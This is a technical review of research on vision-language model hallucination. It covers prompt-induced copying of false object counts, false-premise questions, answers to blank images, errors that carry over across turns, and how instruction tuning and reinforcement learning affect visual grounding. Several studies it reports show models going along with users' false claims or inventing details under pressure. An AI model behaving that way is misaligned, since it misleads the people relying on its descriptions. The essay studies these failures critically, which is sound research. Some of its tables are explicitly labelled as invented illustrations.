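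### Asking for too many waterlilies

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used prompts that overstated the number of objects in an image, rather than prompts that mentioned an absent object. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters, on CountBench, a set of 491 captioned images. They first asked "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the images that the model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the image showed, for instance four waterlilies when there were three. They called it a prompt-induced hallucination when the model went along with the false number.

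When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They copied the false number roughly 20% to 40% of the time, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they copied it 80% to 90% of the time, and the size of the overstatement made little difference. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They disabled one head at a time by replacing its output at every position with its average over all positions, which removes any information the head passed on about particular words. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed the answer from a copied number to the true one. They then disabled the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from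 the same layers.

| Replies to the false request (%) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, all heads working | 42.58 | 56.51 | 64.10 |
| False number, random heads disabled | 37.80 | 54.60 | 58.30 |
| False number, selected heads disabled | 1.42 | 3.22 | 10.19 |
| True number, all heads working | 45.68 | 37.70 | 30.54 |
| True number, random heads disabled | 48.50 | 39.00 | 34.00 |
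| True number, selected heads disabled | 77.80 | 70.66 | 70.90 |

The random control shows that the choice of heads mattered. Disabling the selected heads did little harm to ordinary counting. Accuracy on the neutral question rose by 4.35 points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than one point for the other two models.

However, some replies that stopped copying the number still didn't give the correct count. In Qwen2-VL, copying fell by 53 points but correct counts rose by only 33. In the other 20 points or so, the replies gave a different number or none. That gap was about 9 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 14 for Janus-Pro. Each model had counted correctly on all of its images when asked neutrally.

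Rudman and colleagues next tested the same heads on colour. They used photographs from Visual CounterFact and requests such as "Describe the purple banana" when the banana was yellow. This is a useful check because they had chosen the heads for their effect on counting. Hallucinations fell from 99.04% to 4.79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.73% to 20.28% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85.22% to 44.58% in Janus-Pro. A reply that mentioned no colour counted as a success in these figures. The share of replies that named the right colour rose to 79%, 70% and 45% respectively.

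### Why the shared heads point to the language model

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders and connect them to the language model differently, but both use Qwen2 as the language model. The two models share five of their top ten heads, including the two highest-ranked. Two sets of ten chosen at random from hundreds of heads would usually have none in common. The copying mechanism is therefore most likely in the language model. Most of the shared heads are in the first layer, which fits the idea that the false number enters the calculation before the model has done much to combine text and image.

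This evidence locates the mechanism but doesn't show which stage of training produced it. Copying words from the input is also useful, so the heads may not exist mainly to make models agree. Their attention patterns didn't reveal a clear function. In Janus-Pro, which has a different language model, the top head attended mostly to image tokens.

### The role of the model's confidence

The paper concludes that these errors come from copying and not from failures of perception, but its results suggest that the two interact. Under the neutral question, the models gave the true number a high probability when there were up to four objects. With five or more, which is also when copying became common, that probability fell and the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rose. Across individual images, the correlation between the neutral question's probabilities and copying was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37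 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision, so the probabilities account for 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation in copying. The interaction thus seems moderate in the first two models and almost absent in the third.

Keeping only correctly counted images doesn't guarantee that the model had a firm count, either. The models got 48% to 56% of the seven-object images right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A stricter filter would keep only images that the model counts correctly under several neutral wordings.

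Because the filter excludes most perception failures, the study also can't be used to measure how much perception contributes to errors overall, or whether copying contributes more. The models failed the neutral question on roughly a fifth of CountBench, and Rudman and colleagues removed those images before the main test, which is a sensible way to isolate copying.

### Do instructions matter most?

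Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to compare causes directly. Their benchmark, HalluScope, separates poor perception, learned expectations about which objects appear together, and false premises in the question. It has two sets of 3,000 images. For a photograph of a baseball game, the four questions are:

- whether it contains a baseball bat, which is there
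- whether it contains a statue, which is absent and unrelated to the scene
- whether it contains a baseball cap, which is absent but plausible
- what logo appears on the cap worn by the batter, which falsely assumes that there is a cap

To find a plausible absent object, the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of objects go together:

association of a and b = log [ p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

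The value is zero if two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. For each object absent from the photograph, the researchers added up its values with all the objects present, then chose the one with the highest total.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first image set. The "minus guessing" column is an added calculation, explained below. For the last column, another language model judged whether the reply rejected the false premise.

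| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, minus guessing | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 29.8 | 41.6 |
| Molmo 7B | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

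Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come largely from text, above all from what the instruction presupposes. Their comparison of two questions supports this. Asking whether the cap is present and asking about its logo concern the same absent object in the same photograph, so the encoder's output is identical, yet every model did at least 15 points worse when the question presupposed the cap was there. They also fine-tuned models to reject such premises.

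However, that gap is hard to interpret because the two questions differ in format. A model that can't tell whether there is a cap can still get the yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing, but it will almost never get the logo question right by luck, because it has to say without being asked that there is no cap. As in the earlier probe example, the "minus guessing" column corrects for this by doubling the yes-or-no accuracy and subtracting 100. This assumes that the model guesses yes and no equally often when it can't tell. By this measure, three of the five models did better on the false premise than on the plain question, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse, and only Qwen2-VL did much worse.

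This correction probably goes too far. A model with high confidence that there is a cap isn't guessing, and a model with a yes-bias will guess "yes" more than half the time. The true effect of the premise likely lies between the raw gap and the corrected one. A fairer comparison would add a question such as "What logo is on the cap, if there is a cap?", which has the same format without the presupposition.

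The evidence that perception is reliable is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper states that all the models scored above 85% on present and unrelated objects, but Molmo scored 76.5% on unrelated objects in the second image set. More importantly, these questions are easy. Recognizing that a baseball photograph contains no statue takes much less visual detail than recognizing whether something on a player's head is a cap. In the paper's example, the object detector reported a baseball cap before a later check removed it. A wrong "yes" about a plausible object can therefore be a perception failure, but HalluScope counts it as an effect of expectations.

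In the lamp experiment, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" every time it was asked about an absent lamp, but in this table it correctly answered "no" for 91.1% of unrelated absent objects. Its bias toward "yes" evidently depends a great deal on the set-up and on how plausible the object is.

### Demanding an answer

When a detail is missing from an image, the only right response is to say so. For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images with missing details, such as unreadable name badges and clocks that show no time. They asked MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL about each image in five increasingly forceful ways. For a name badge, the mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, the next politely asked the model to try to transcribe it, and the most forceful ordered it to give the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

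The models invented details much more often in response to the polite request than to the mildest wording, but more forceful wording did not always produce more hallucinations. The rate dropped at the third level for Qwen3-VL, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V. The researchers suggest that strong pressure can trigger the refusals that models learned in safety training.

We can't learn much about tone from the rise at the start, because the mildest version is a different task. In that version the model is asked whether a name is visible, so a plain "no" is correct, while in all the others it is asked for the name itself. The later drops don't necessarily mean that the models used the image better. In one published example, the model invented a name at the third level, and at the fifth it declined to give the name because of privacy and security. This counts as a correct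 response in the study, but the model didn't recognize that the badge was unreadable. In another example, the model read an unreadable clock as 10:10, explaining that watch advertisements often show that time, and then changed its answer to 9:07 under the strongest wording.

### What "visual sycophancy" has counted

Models can also invent details when nobody pressures them. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine models ordinary questions about images that they had replaced with black ones. They used three measures:

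- Latent anomaly detection is how much more likely the blank image makes statements such as "The image is completely black".
- The visual necessity score is how much the model's output probabilities depend on the image.
- The competition score compares the likelihood of the model's own reply with that of the likeliest of several prewritten refusals.

The researchers called it visual sycophancy when the blank image registered on the first measure and affected the second, but the model still gave a definite answer. This happened in 28.1% of 9,000 model-question pairs. In 47.8%, the model refused or pointed out the problem. The remaining pairs failed one of the first two measures.

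Earlier versions of the paper reported very different results. The third version's abstract put visual sycophancy at 72.9% and reported no robust refusals. The first four versions treated any reply with a positive competition score as sycophantic, on the assumption that every reply to a blank image is made up. But a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own reply than to a sentence someone else wrote, even when its reply is a refusal. In the data for the corrected version, the score was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached this step, and 4,299 of those replies were refusals. Sycophancy shares quoted from the first four versions therefore include many replies in which the model correctly said it couldn't see anything. Hong and Quan have since withdrawn the claim that visual sycophancy dominates.

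The corrected 28.1% comes from blank images, so it still isn't a share of ordinary hallucinations. "Sycophancy" is also a misleading name for it, since the user hasn't expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. The result is closer to the missing-image tests, which measure the model's tendency to answer when it should object.

The rate ranged from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B. Models that did well with blank images could still be misled by a question. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer for only 1.1% of the blank images, but when the image conflicted with the question, in 14.3% of cases it asserted that an absent object implied by the question was there.

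### Mistakes that carry over

In a conversation, a false premise can also come from the model's own earlier reply. If a model hallucinates a chair in its first answer and then describes the chair's colour in its second, the earlier text may have caused the second error. But both errors could also come from the same weak visual signal. To tell these apart, a researcher can plant the first mistake and compare it with a neutral conversation of the same length:

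carry-over effect = error rate after a planted mistake − error rate after a neutral conversation

Suppose a model gets the banana's colour wrong 10% of the time with no earlier conversation, 14% after a neutral conversation, and 46% after a reply that wrongly called the banana yellow. Length then accounts for 4 percentage points and the planted mistake for 32.

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in the third turn of each of 4,992 six-turn conversations about unedited photographs. They replaced one fact with a plausible false one, such as a leopard for a cheetah or orange for red. Accuracy fell sharply in turns three to five, but recovered significantly in the sixth, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again.

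They attribute the fall to "visual fading", in which the growing text history suppresses the visual evidence. When the image comes first in the conversation, later words cannot change the vectors at its image tokens, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The visual evidence was therefore as good in turn five as in turn one, and the recovery suggests that the models could still use it, which is good evidence of a use failure. Whether the evidence "faded" is less clear, because a request to look again also implies that something in the conversation was wrong, and a model may respond to that. The questions also change from turn to turn, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions.

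In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let mistakes arise naturally in conversation. An examiner model interviewed each vision-language model about an image, with a realistic goal such as finding a parking space. It mixed regular questions and follow-ups with questions about absent objects and questions based on false premises. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image was 8 to 18 percentage points higher in the interviews than when the models were asked for a brief caption. Models repeated and built on their own unsupported claims, and they did worst when they needed to reject a premise or decline to answer.

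These interviews are more realistic than isolated questions, but they change several things at once. A brief caption covers the most prominent objects, whereas an interview eventually reaches small and obscure ones, which are harder to see. The examiner also sets traps. The difference was smaller when the interviews were compared with yes-or-no questions about objects, which also contain traps. InternVL3 8B's accuracy was 61.65% on those questions and 58.49% in the interviews. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 66.90% and 58.36%, respectively, and GPT-4o's changed by less than one percentage point. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

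### Longer answers

Long descriptions have a similar problem within a single reply, because each sentence becomes part of the text that the model continues. In a long description, false objects tend to appear towards the end. Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself was responsible. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 describe 500 photographs and recorded where each false object appeared:

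position = the object's place in the reply / length of the reply

They then cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. In another version, they kept the full photograph but put two sentences of accurate description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the false objects appear earlier. The researchers infer that models start adding false objects when they have already listed the objects they recognized but the description is still not complete.

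Their explanation fits both results, although an earlier position doesn't mean more false objects in total. It also leaves a role for perception, since a model that recognizes more of the photograph will take longer to run out of real objects to mention. The false objects weren't random. When the team used five different prompts for each photograph, only about 30% of the false mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five replies. Something about the photograph kept leading the models to the same mistakes, perhaps a resemblance to the false object or the presence of things usually found with it. Asking for a short description, or for only what is clearly visible, should remove some of the pressure to fill space.

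### Agreement or use of evidence?

A model may accept a user's false statement because it treats the user's words as evidence about the image, rather than out of sycophancy. People who ask about the colour of a chair have usually seen one, so the question is evidence that the image contains a chair. A model that ignored such evidence would do worse on blurred photographs.

Ordinary weighing of evidence could explain the main pattern in the waterlily experiment. Suppose the request favours the number it states over the true count by 10 to 1. If there are three waterlilies and the request states four, the image might favour three by 50 to 1, so the model answers three. If there are eight and the request states nine, the image might favour eight by only 2 to 1, so the model answers nine. The request carries the same weight in both cases, and the model follows it in the second only because the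 visual evidence is weaker.

Two other findings in that experiment don't fit this explanation. A picture of nine cats is such strong evidence against fifty-nine that no reasonable amount of trust in the user would outweigh it. The form of the replies also suggests direct copying. The requests gave the number as a digit, and Janus-Pro was wrong 99% of the time when it replied with a digit but 45% of the time when it spelled the number out. Trust in the user wouldn't by itself explain this difference, since the model could have written "four" as easily as "4". But LLaVA-OneVision spelled out 92% of its numbers and got half of those wrong, so word-for-word copying can't explain all the errors.

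Li, Ji and colleagues tested more direct pressure with MM-SY, a benchmark that covers ten visual tasks, and found that vision-language models agree with users who contradict what the image shows. Pi, Miao and colleagues report in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* that this behaviour is considerably stronger with images than with text. The difference suggests that the visual evidence is weaker, or that models give it less weight, because a purely conversational tendency to agree should be about as strong with a picture as with a written description of it.

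Changing who makes the false claim would help separate the explanations. In the test below, the banana is blue, and only the source of the word "yellow" changes.

| Source of "yellow" | A model that weighs evidence | A model that agrees with the user | A model that copies from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who has seen the banana | "Yellow" only if the image is unclear | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
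| A random colour generator | "Blue" | "Blue" | "Yellow" |
| A stranger who has seen the banana and whom the user hopes to prove wrong | "Yellow" only if the image is unclear | "Blue" | "Yellow" |

A real model may do some of each. Even if the test showed that a model clearly tends to agree, it wouldn't show which stage of training caused this.

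## Isolating the effect of instruction tuning

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share attention heads that copy numbers from the prompt. Identifying these heads shows where the copying happens, but not when the models learned to do it. To find out whether instruction tuning is responsible, researchers have to change the tuning and keep everything else the same.

### The experiment the claim needs

The ideal experiment holds the vision encoder, the image data and the base language model (one that has only learned to continue text) constant. It varies only the instruction tuning and measures hallucination before and after. Testing both text and visual instruction tuning takes four models, all trained on the same photographs and the same facts about them for the same number of steps. The models differ in whether the language model first trained on text conversations and whether the facts come as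 plain captions or as questions and answers. The error rates below are invented.

| Language model | Trained on plain captions | Trained on visual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 24% |
| Already tuned on text conversations | 22% | 34% |

Visual instruction tuning adds 4 points to the base model's error rate but 12 points to the text-tuned model's. Eight of those 12 points arise only when both kinds of tuning are present, so someone who built only the models in the bottom row would wrongly attribute all 12 to visual instruction tuning alone.

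Comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because they usually also differ in their encoders, language models, image resolution and training images. Two versions of one model, saved before and after its official instruction-tuning stage, make a better comparison, but the earlier version may already have been trained on many questions and answers, as Qwen3-VL's had.

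An untuned model is also hard to test because it is bad at following instructions. If asked "What colour is this banana?", it may reply with another question, as if continuing a quiz. Suppose it answers only 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while the tuned model answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong. Tuning has doubled the number of errors but cut the error rate among answers from 25% to 20%. Neither comparison is fair if the untuned model answered mainly the easy questions.

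Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, reduced this problem with a program that searches a rambling reply for the letter or wording of one of the offered options. Another approach is to skip the reply and compare the probabilities of two ways to finish a sentence:

preference for the image = log p("blue" | image, "The banana is") − log p("yellow" | image, "The banana is")

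A positive value means the model favours what the picture shows. This measure works for both tuned and untuned models, but it can't capture behaviour that appears only in conversation, such as agreeing with the user.

### How tuning could cause hallucination

The answers used in instruction tuning may contain false details. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's visual instructions and their answers without seeing the pictures, so it could add a plausible object that wasn't there. A model trained on enough of these answers would learn to do the same.

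Training may also reward answers that don't require the image. If a model already predicts "yellow" with 99% probability from the question alone, its loss on that example is 0.01 (−log 0.99). Information from the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.01, so the example teaches the model almost nothing about using images.

Finally, training answers may be true but more detailed than the encoder can support. For example, a photograph 3,360 pixels wide might show a banana with a sticker 40 pixels wide. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels wide, the sticker becomes 4 pixels wide and covers about 8% of one grid square. If the encoder then produces the same vectors with and without the sticker, a training answer that mentions the sticker is true but can't be based on the encoder's output.

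Now take 100 training photographs like this one. In 40 of them the banana has a sticker, and the person writing the captions, who saw the full-size photographs, mentioned it in 30. Every caption is true. But the model can't tell which bananas have stickers, so it has to give "sticker" the same probability p in all 100 cases:

loss = −30 log p − 70 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.3. If the model describes 100 new photographs of this kind and picks its words according to their probabilities, it will mention a sticker in about 30 of them. Stickers are on 40% of the bananas, so about 12 of the mentions will be true and 18 false. A model that always picks the most likely wording would never mention a sticker here, but it would mention one every time if more than half of the training captions did.

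Either a sharper encoder or training captions that don't mention stickers would prevent the 18 errors, so the encoder and the tuning both contribute to them. A model also learns from detailed captions when to stop describing an image. If the captions regularly go on to describe details the encoder can't resolve, the model learns to go on too, and it can only base the extra sentences on what similar images usually contain.

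### Where the claim came from

The idea that visual instruction tuning makes hallucination worse goes back to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced the POPE questions. Li, Du and colleagues asked five of that year's models for short captions and compared the results with published scores for smaller, older models. The table shows three of the new models and one older one, OSCAR.

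| Model | Average caption length | Captions with a false object (%) | Mentioned objects that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Not given | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7 | 10.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Li, Du and colleagues suggested that visual instruction tuning might cause hallucination, because the smaller models tended to hallucinate less. But InstructBLIP, which had also been tuned this way, did better than any of the older models. They thought this might be because its instructions came from existing datasets and were fairly short, whereas most of the other models had learned from long answers written by text-only language models. This explanation combines two possible causes, false details and excess detail in the training answers. The comparison couldn't show that either was the cause, since the models also differed in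 other ways.

They also found that about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large photograph collection. Most visual instruction data drew on COCO, so they concluded that models hallucinate objects that are common in that data. But objects like chairs and tables are also common in web captions and ordinary text, so earlier training could have produced the same pattern.

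Other teams then tried to clean up the training answers. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, mention HalluciDoctor, which cross-checked instruction data for hallucinations, and LURE, which rewrote descriptions to contain fewer of them. In their own experiment, completed in 2023, they tried to change only the style of the answers. They had LLaVA's language model rewrite about 158,000 training conversations in its own words, then check that the meaning was the same. Training on the new version raised the smaller LLaVA's POPE score from 85.9 to 87.2. Another model, QwenVL, gained only 0.1. Style may therefore matter in some models even when the facts don't change, although the rewriting could have dropped doubtful details without the automatic check catching it.

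In the same study, Jing, Fei and Lu used the original training data to train one LLaVA with the language model frozen and another with it unfrozen. The frozen version scored 84.1 on POPE and the unfrozen version 85.9, so letting visual instruction tuning change the language model reduced errors about objects. This isn't a full test of tuning, because the projector learned from the instructions in both cases, and the language model, Vicuna, had already been trained on text conversations. POPE's short yes-or-no questions also wouldn't reveal any harm from overly detailed captions. But this result and the improvement on WhatIfVis after fine-tuning both count against the claim that visual instruction tuning generally makes hallucination worse.

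### Two kinds of text tuning

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* comes closer to the ideal experiment, because the compared models differ only in how their language models learned to follow text instructions. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) starts with three base language models and tunes each in two ways on the same 29,000 examples. Standard tuning teaches the model to answer a question directly. The alternative, called CINGS, places a relevant passage before the answer and trains the model only on the words of the answer:

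standard loss = −Σ log p(answer word | question, earlier answer words)

CINGS loss = −Σ log p(answer word | question, passage, earlier answer words)

With CINGS, a model can reduce its loss by using the passage instead of its memory. This training uses no images. The researchers then turned every language model into a vision-language model with the same LLaVA training. In the table, "false objects" means the share of objects mentioned in descriptions that were missing from the image.

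| Base language model | POPE, standard | POPE, CINGS | False objects, standard (%) | False objects, CINGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 87.7 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9 | 88.8 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

The CINGS models' descriptions covered slightly more of the objects that were present, so saying less doesn't explain these results. Their accuracy also fell less towards the end of long descriptions. The POPE gains are small enough that chance could explain some individual gains, but all three go in the same direction.

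The "Hal" score from the AMBER benchmark fell for Llama 2 and rose for the other two models. This result is harder to interpret because the results table marks higher scores as better, but AMBER normally uses "Hal" for the share of descriptions with any hallucination, where higher is worse. The results are mixed either way.

The way a language model learns to answer text questions can affect how often it later hallucinates about images. The experiment doesn't show whether standard tuning did any harm, because both versions had been tuned. The base model may have been just as prone to hallucination as the standard-tuned version, and CINGS may have improved on it. Putting each untuned language model through the same LLaVA training would answer this.

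The researchers attribute part of the improvement to weaker priors. Without a passage, the CINGS models answered text questions about as well as the standard models or worse. The researchers suggest that the models had gradually forgotten some of their knowledge and so relied more on the input they were given.

### Training photographs with an object covered

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for bias that models had picked up from their training images. For their test, POPEv2, they took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked the models whether the object was there.

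LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly answered "no" for 49.0% of the covered objects. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which processes images at higher resolution, did so for 66.2%. In the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy fell as the models grew, from 94.2% with 2 billion parameters to 77.8% with 7 billion and 64.2% with 72 billion. Better vision seems to help, but a larger language model may have stronger priors.

A wrong "yes" isn't always a sign of bias, though. In one example, a woman and a girl are looking at a black rectangle where a laptop used to be, and a person might well guess that it is a laptop. The test also can't show which training stage was responsible for a bias, because developers use COCO for both caption training and visual instruction tuning.

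The team blames the output layer, which converts the final vector into word scores. Probes on the language model's internal vectors detected whether an object was present with about 95% accuracy, compared with 80.79% for the model's answers. But the probes averaged the vectors from many positions, whereas the output layer receives only the vector from the last position. If earlier layers didn't move the information to that position, the output layer couldn't have used it.

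Their remedy, Obliviate, retrains only the output layer, about 2% of the model. It has the model describe its training images again, finds the phrases that contain false objects, and makes those phrases less likely while continuing to train on correct answers. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on covered objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%.

Much of that gain came from saying "no" more often. The published scores imply that the model's accuracy on visible objects fell from 95.4% to 82.0%. A standard measure called d′ separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general preference for "yes" or "no":

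d′ = z(share of visible objects accepted) − z(share of covered objects accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The value rises from 1.66 to 1.92, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the headline figure. Obliviate also reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a false object from 46.7% to 34.7%, which a preference for "no" can't directly explain. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, that share barely changed, from 15.7% to 15.3%.

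### Training that makes the image optional

Han and colleagues tested an extreme case of training without visual evidence, which they call blind visual instruction tuning. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on visual questions and answers with the images withheld, then gave them the usual training with images. The table shows how adding the blind stage changed the models' final scores, in percentage points.

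| Language model | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on a mix that favours language tasks | +1.24 | +1.95 | −0.72 | +0.70 |
| Pretrained on a mix that balances language and vision | +1.31 | +2.23 | −1.03 | +0.73 |

Scores improved most where a model can work out the answer from general knowledge, and fell where it has to read something in the picture. We'd expect this if the blind stage had taught the models to rely on the question. Han and colleagues advise against making the blind stage standard practice, since a model should notice when an image is missing. However, they didn't measure whether the finished models hallucinated more. They also didn't run a control in which the models saw the same questions twice with the images, so some of the gains may come from the extra practice.

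Two other teams tried to make training depend more on the image. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, kept LLaVA's data but trained the model to predict the question as well as the answer. A question about a cap's logo is much easier to predict if the model has noticed the cap. They measured how much the picture helped the model predict an answer:

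visual contribution = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | random noise, question)

In a small model, this rose by 9%. Errors in descriptions also fell, by 2.2 percentage points when counted by description and 1.7 when counted by object. The data and architecture were the same, so the training objective caused the change, though the model also had more text per picture to learn from.

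*V-GIFT* (2026) adds training tasks that are meant to be impossible without the image, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. These tasks increased the amount of training data by 3% to 10%. With them, the average score of a recent model, OneVision-1.5, on four visual benchmarks rose from 65.7 to 66.9. Adding the same amount of ordinary instruction data instead gave a score of 65.6.

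This supports the idea that ordinary instruction data gives models too little practice at using images, but it's weak evidence about hallucination. V-GIFT raised POPE scores by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, about as much as they varied between training runs. On OneVision-1.5, the additional ordinary data did slightly better on POPE (89.0 compared with 88.7).

One of the added tasks may even strengthen language priors. The model has to match marked points in a greyscale photograph to their original colours. Brightness alone often leaves several possible colours, so a model that recognizes a banana can do well by choosing yellow, although the researchers say that language priors can't help with this task.

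### Expectations from text pretraining

Text pretraining is the main alternative explanation, because a model can learn that bananas are yellow before instruction tuning. Han and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments on how text pretraining affects later visual ability. In one set, they trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as web pages, code or literature. They then gave every model the same vision encoder and image training.

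The model trained on web pages was best at identifying which of four things was in a picture, and its lead was greatest for small and medium-sized objects. Since the models differed only in their pretraining text, that text must have affected how well they recognized objects or connected them with words.

The "visual prior" in that finding is mostly helpful. The term refers to knowledge from text that makes a model better at visual tasks, not to the tendency to call a blue banana yellow. The test also always offered a correct option, so it couldn't measure how often a model would mention an absent object unprompted. The earlier finding that longer text-only training reduced attention to image tokens is better evidence of a harmful effect, although that study didn't measure wrong answers either.

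Han and colleagues conclude that text pretraining matters most for visual reasoning, while perception depends more on the encoder and visual instruction tuning. They base the claim about tuning on experiments that removed parts of the instruction data. Removing examples that their classifier labelled "perception" hurt performance on general questions and text reading the most, while removing "reasoning" examples did less damage. But there were about 1.8 million perception examples and 0.6 million reasoning ones, so the amount of data removed could explain some of the difference.

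They also sent two of their picture questions to several models without the pictures. GPT-5 Thinking confidently chose "a person's arm", while Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the missing image. QwQ-32B and Kimi K2 also chose answers, although both were text-only models with no visual instruction tuning. Two questions are only anecdotal evidence, and one required a single-phrase answer, but visual instruction tuning isn't necessary for this mistake.

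### Reinforcement tuning on medical questions

Later tuning may improve a medical model's answers while making them depend less on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions with images. They asked each of 400 questions from four benchmarks with the right image, a blank image and a random image from the same benchmark.

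Overall accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%. The share of answers that changed when the image was swapped, which the researchers call image sensitivity, fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. They conclude that the training improved accuracy but degraded visual grounding. The results for the individual benchmarks, with 100 questions each, are less clear. The third column shows the model's accuracy with the right image minus its accuracy with a swapped one, in percentage points.

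| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Advantage of the right image (points) | Answers that changed after a swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62 → 60 | 0 → 4 | 42 → 32 |
| PMC-VQA | 50 → 57 | 25 → 13 | 63 → 55 |
| SLAKE | 60 → 55 | 17 → 6 | 45 → 43 |
| VQA-RAD | 54 → 63 | 9 → 17 | 43 → 29 |

Accuracy rose by nine correct answers out of 400 overall but fell on two of the four benchmarks, so the rise could easily be chance. The fall in image sensitivity is more consistent. But, as in Zhang's blurring test, some answers should stay the same, and a model that answers erratically would seem very sensitive to images.

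On VQA-RAD, fewer answers changed after training, but having the right image helped more. On PMC-VQA, accuracy rose by 7 points with the right images and by 19 points with the wrong ones, which suggests that the model learned to get answers from the questions. Zafar and colleagues therefore have good evidence of weaker grounding on PMC-VQA and some on SLAKE, but not on all four benchmarks.

The study's measure of "hallucinated visual reasoning" counts cases where the model describes a visual finding but gives the same answer after the image is swapped, even if the description was correct. According to Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the study, the reinforcement-trained model kept its answer in 61% of cases where it had described a visual finding, about the same as the 60% for all its answers.

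Another version of the model received reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions. Its image sensitivity was 50.0%, slightly higher than before training, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 56.2%. Only the training with images, then, made the model less sensitive to them overall. But the two versions were trained on different questions, which may matter more than whether the questions included images.

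## Choosing where to apply a fix

Someone trying to reduce a model's hallucinations can use the tests from earlier sections to decide whether to change the prompt, the training data, or one of the model's three components. Changing the component where the error began isn't always the best fix, so the procedure below sorts errors by the fix to try first.

### Sorting 100 hallucinations

Suppose a developer has collected 100 hallucinations from one model and can read its internal vectors. The cheapest test comes first.

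1. Ask about the same image again in three neutral wordings. If the model is right every time, change the prompt.
2. If it is wrong every time, use a probe to look for the missed detail in the encoder's vectors. If this probe and the later readouts all fail, improve the encoder or raise the image resolution.
3. Look for the detail in the image tokens as they enter the language model. If it was readable in the encoder but isn't here, retrain the projector.
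4. Look for the right answer in the later layers, at the last position of the question. If it is readable there, the language model had the evidence but still gave another answer, so change how it weighs evidence.
5. If the detail is readable in the image tokens but never at the last position, add training examples that require the model to find it.

The developer gets these (invented) results.

| Result | Errors | Fix to try first |
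|---|---|---|
| Right under all three neutral wordings | 22 | Prompt |
| Detail not readable anywhere | 16 | Encoder or resolution |
| Readable in the encoder but not in the image tokens | 5 | Projector |
| Readable in the image tokens but not at the last position | 21 | Training data |
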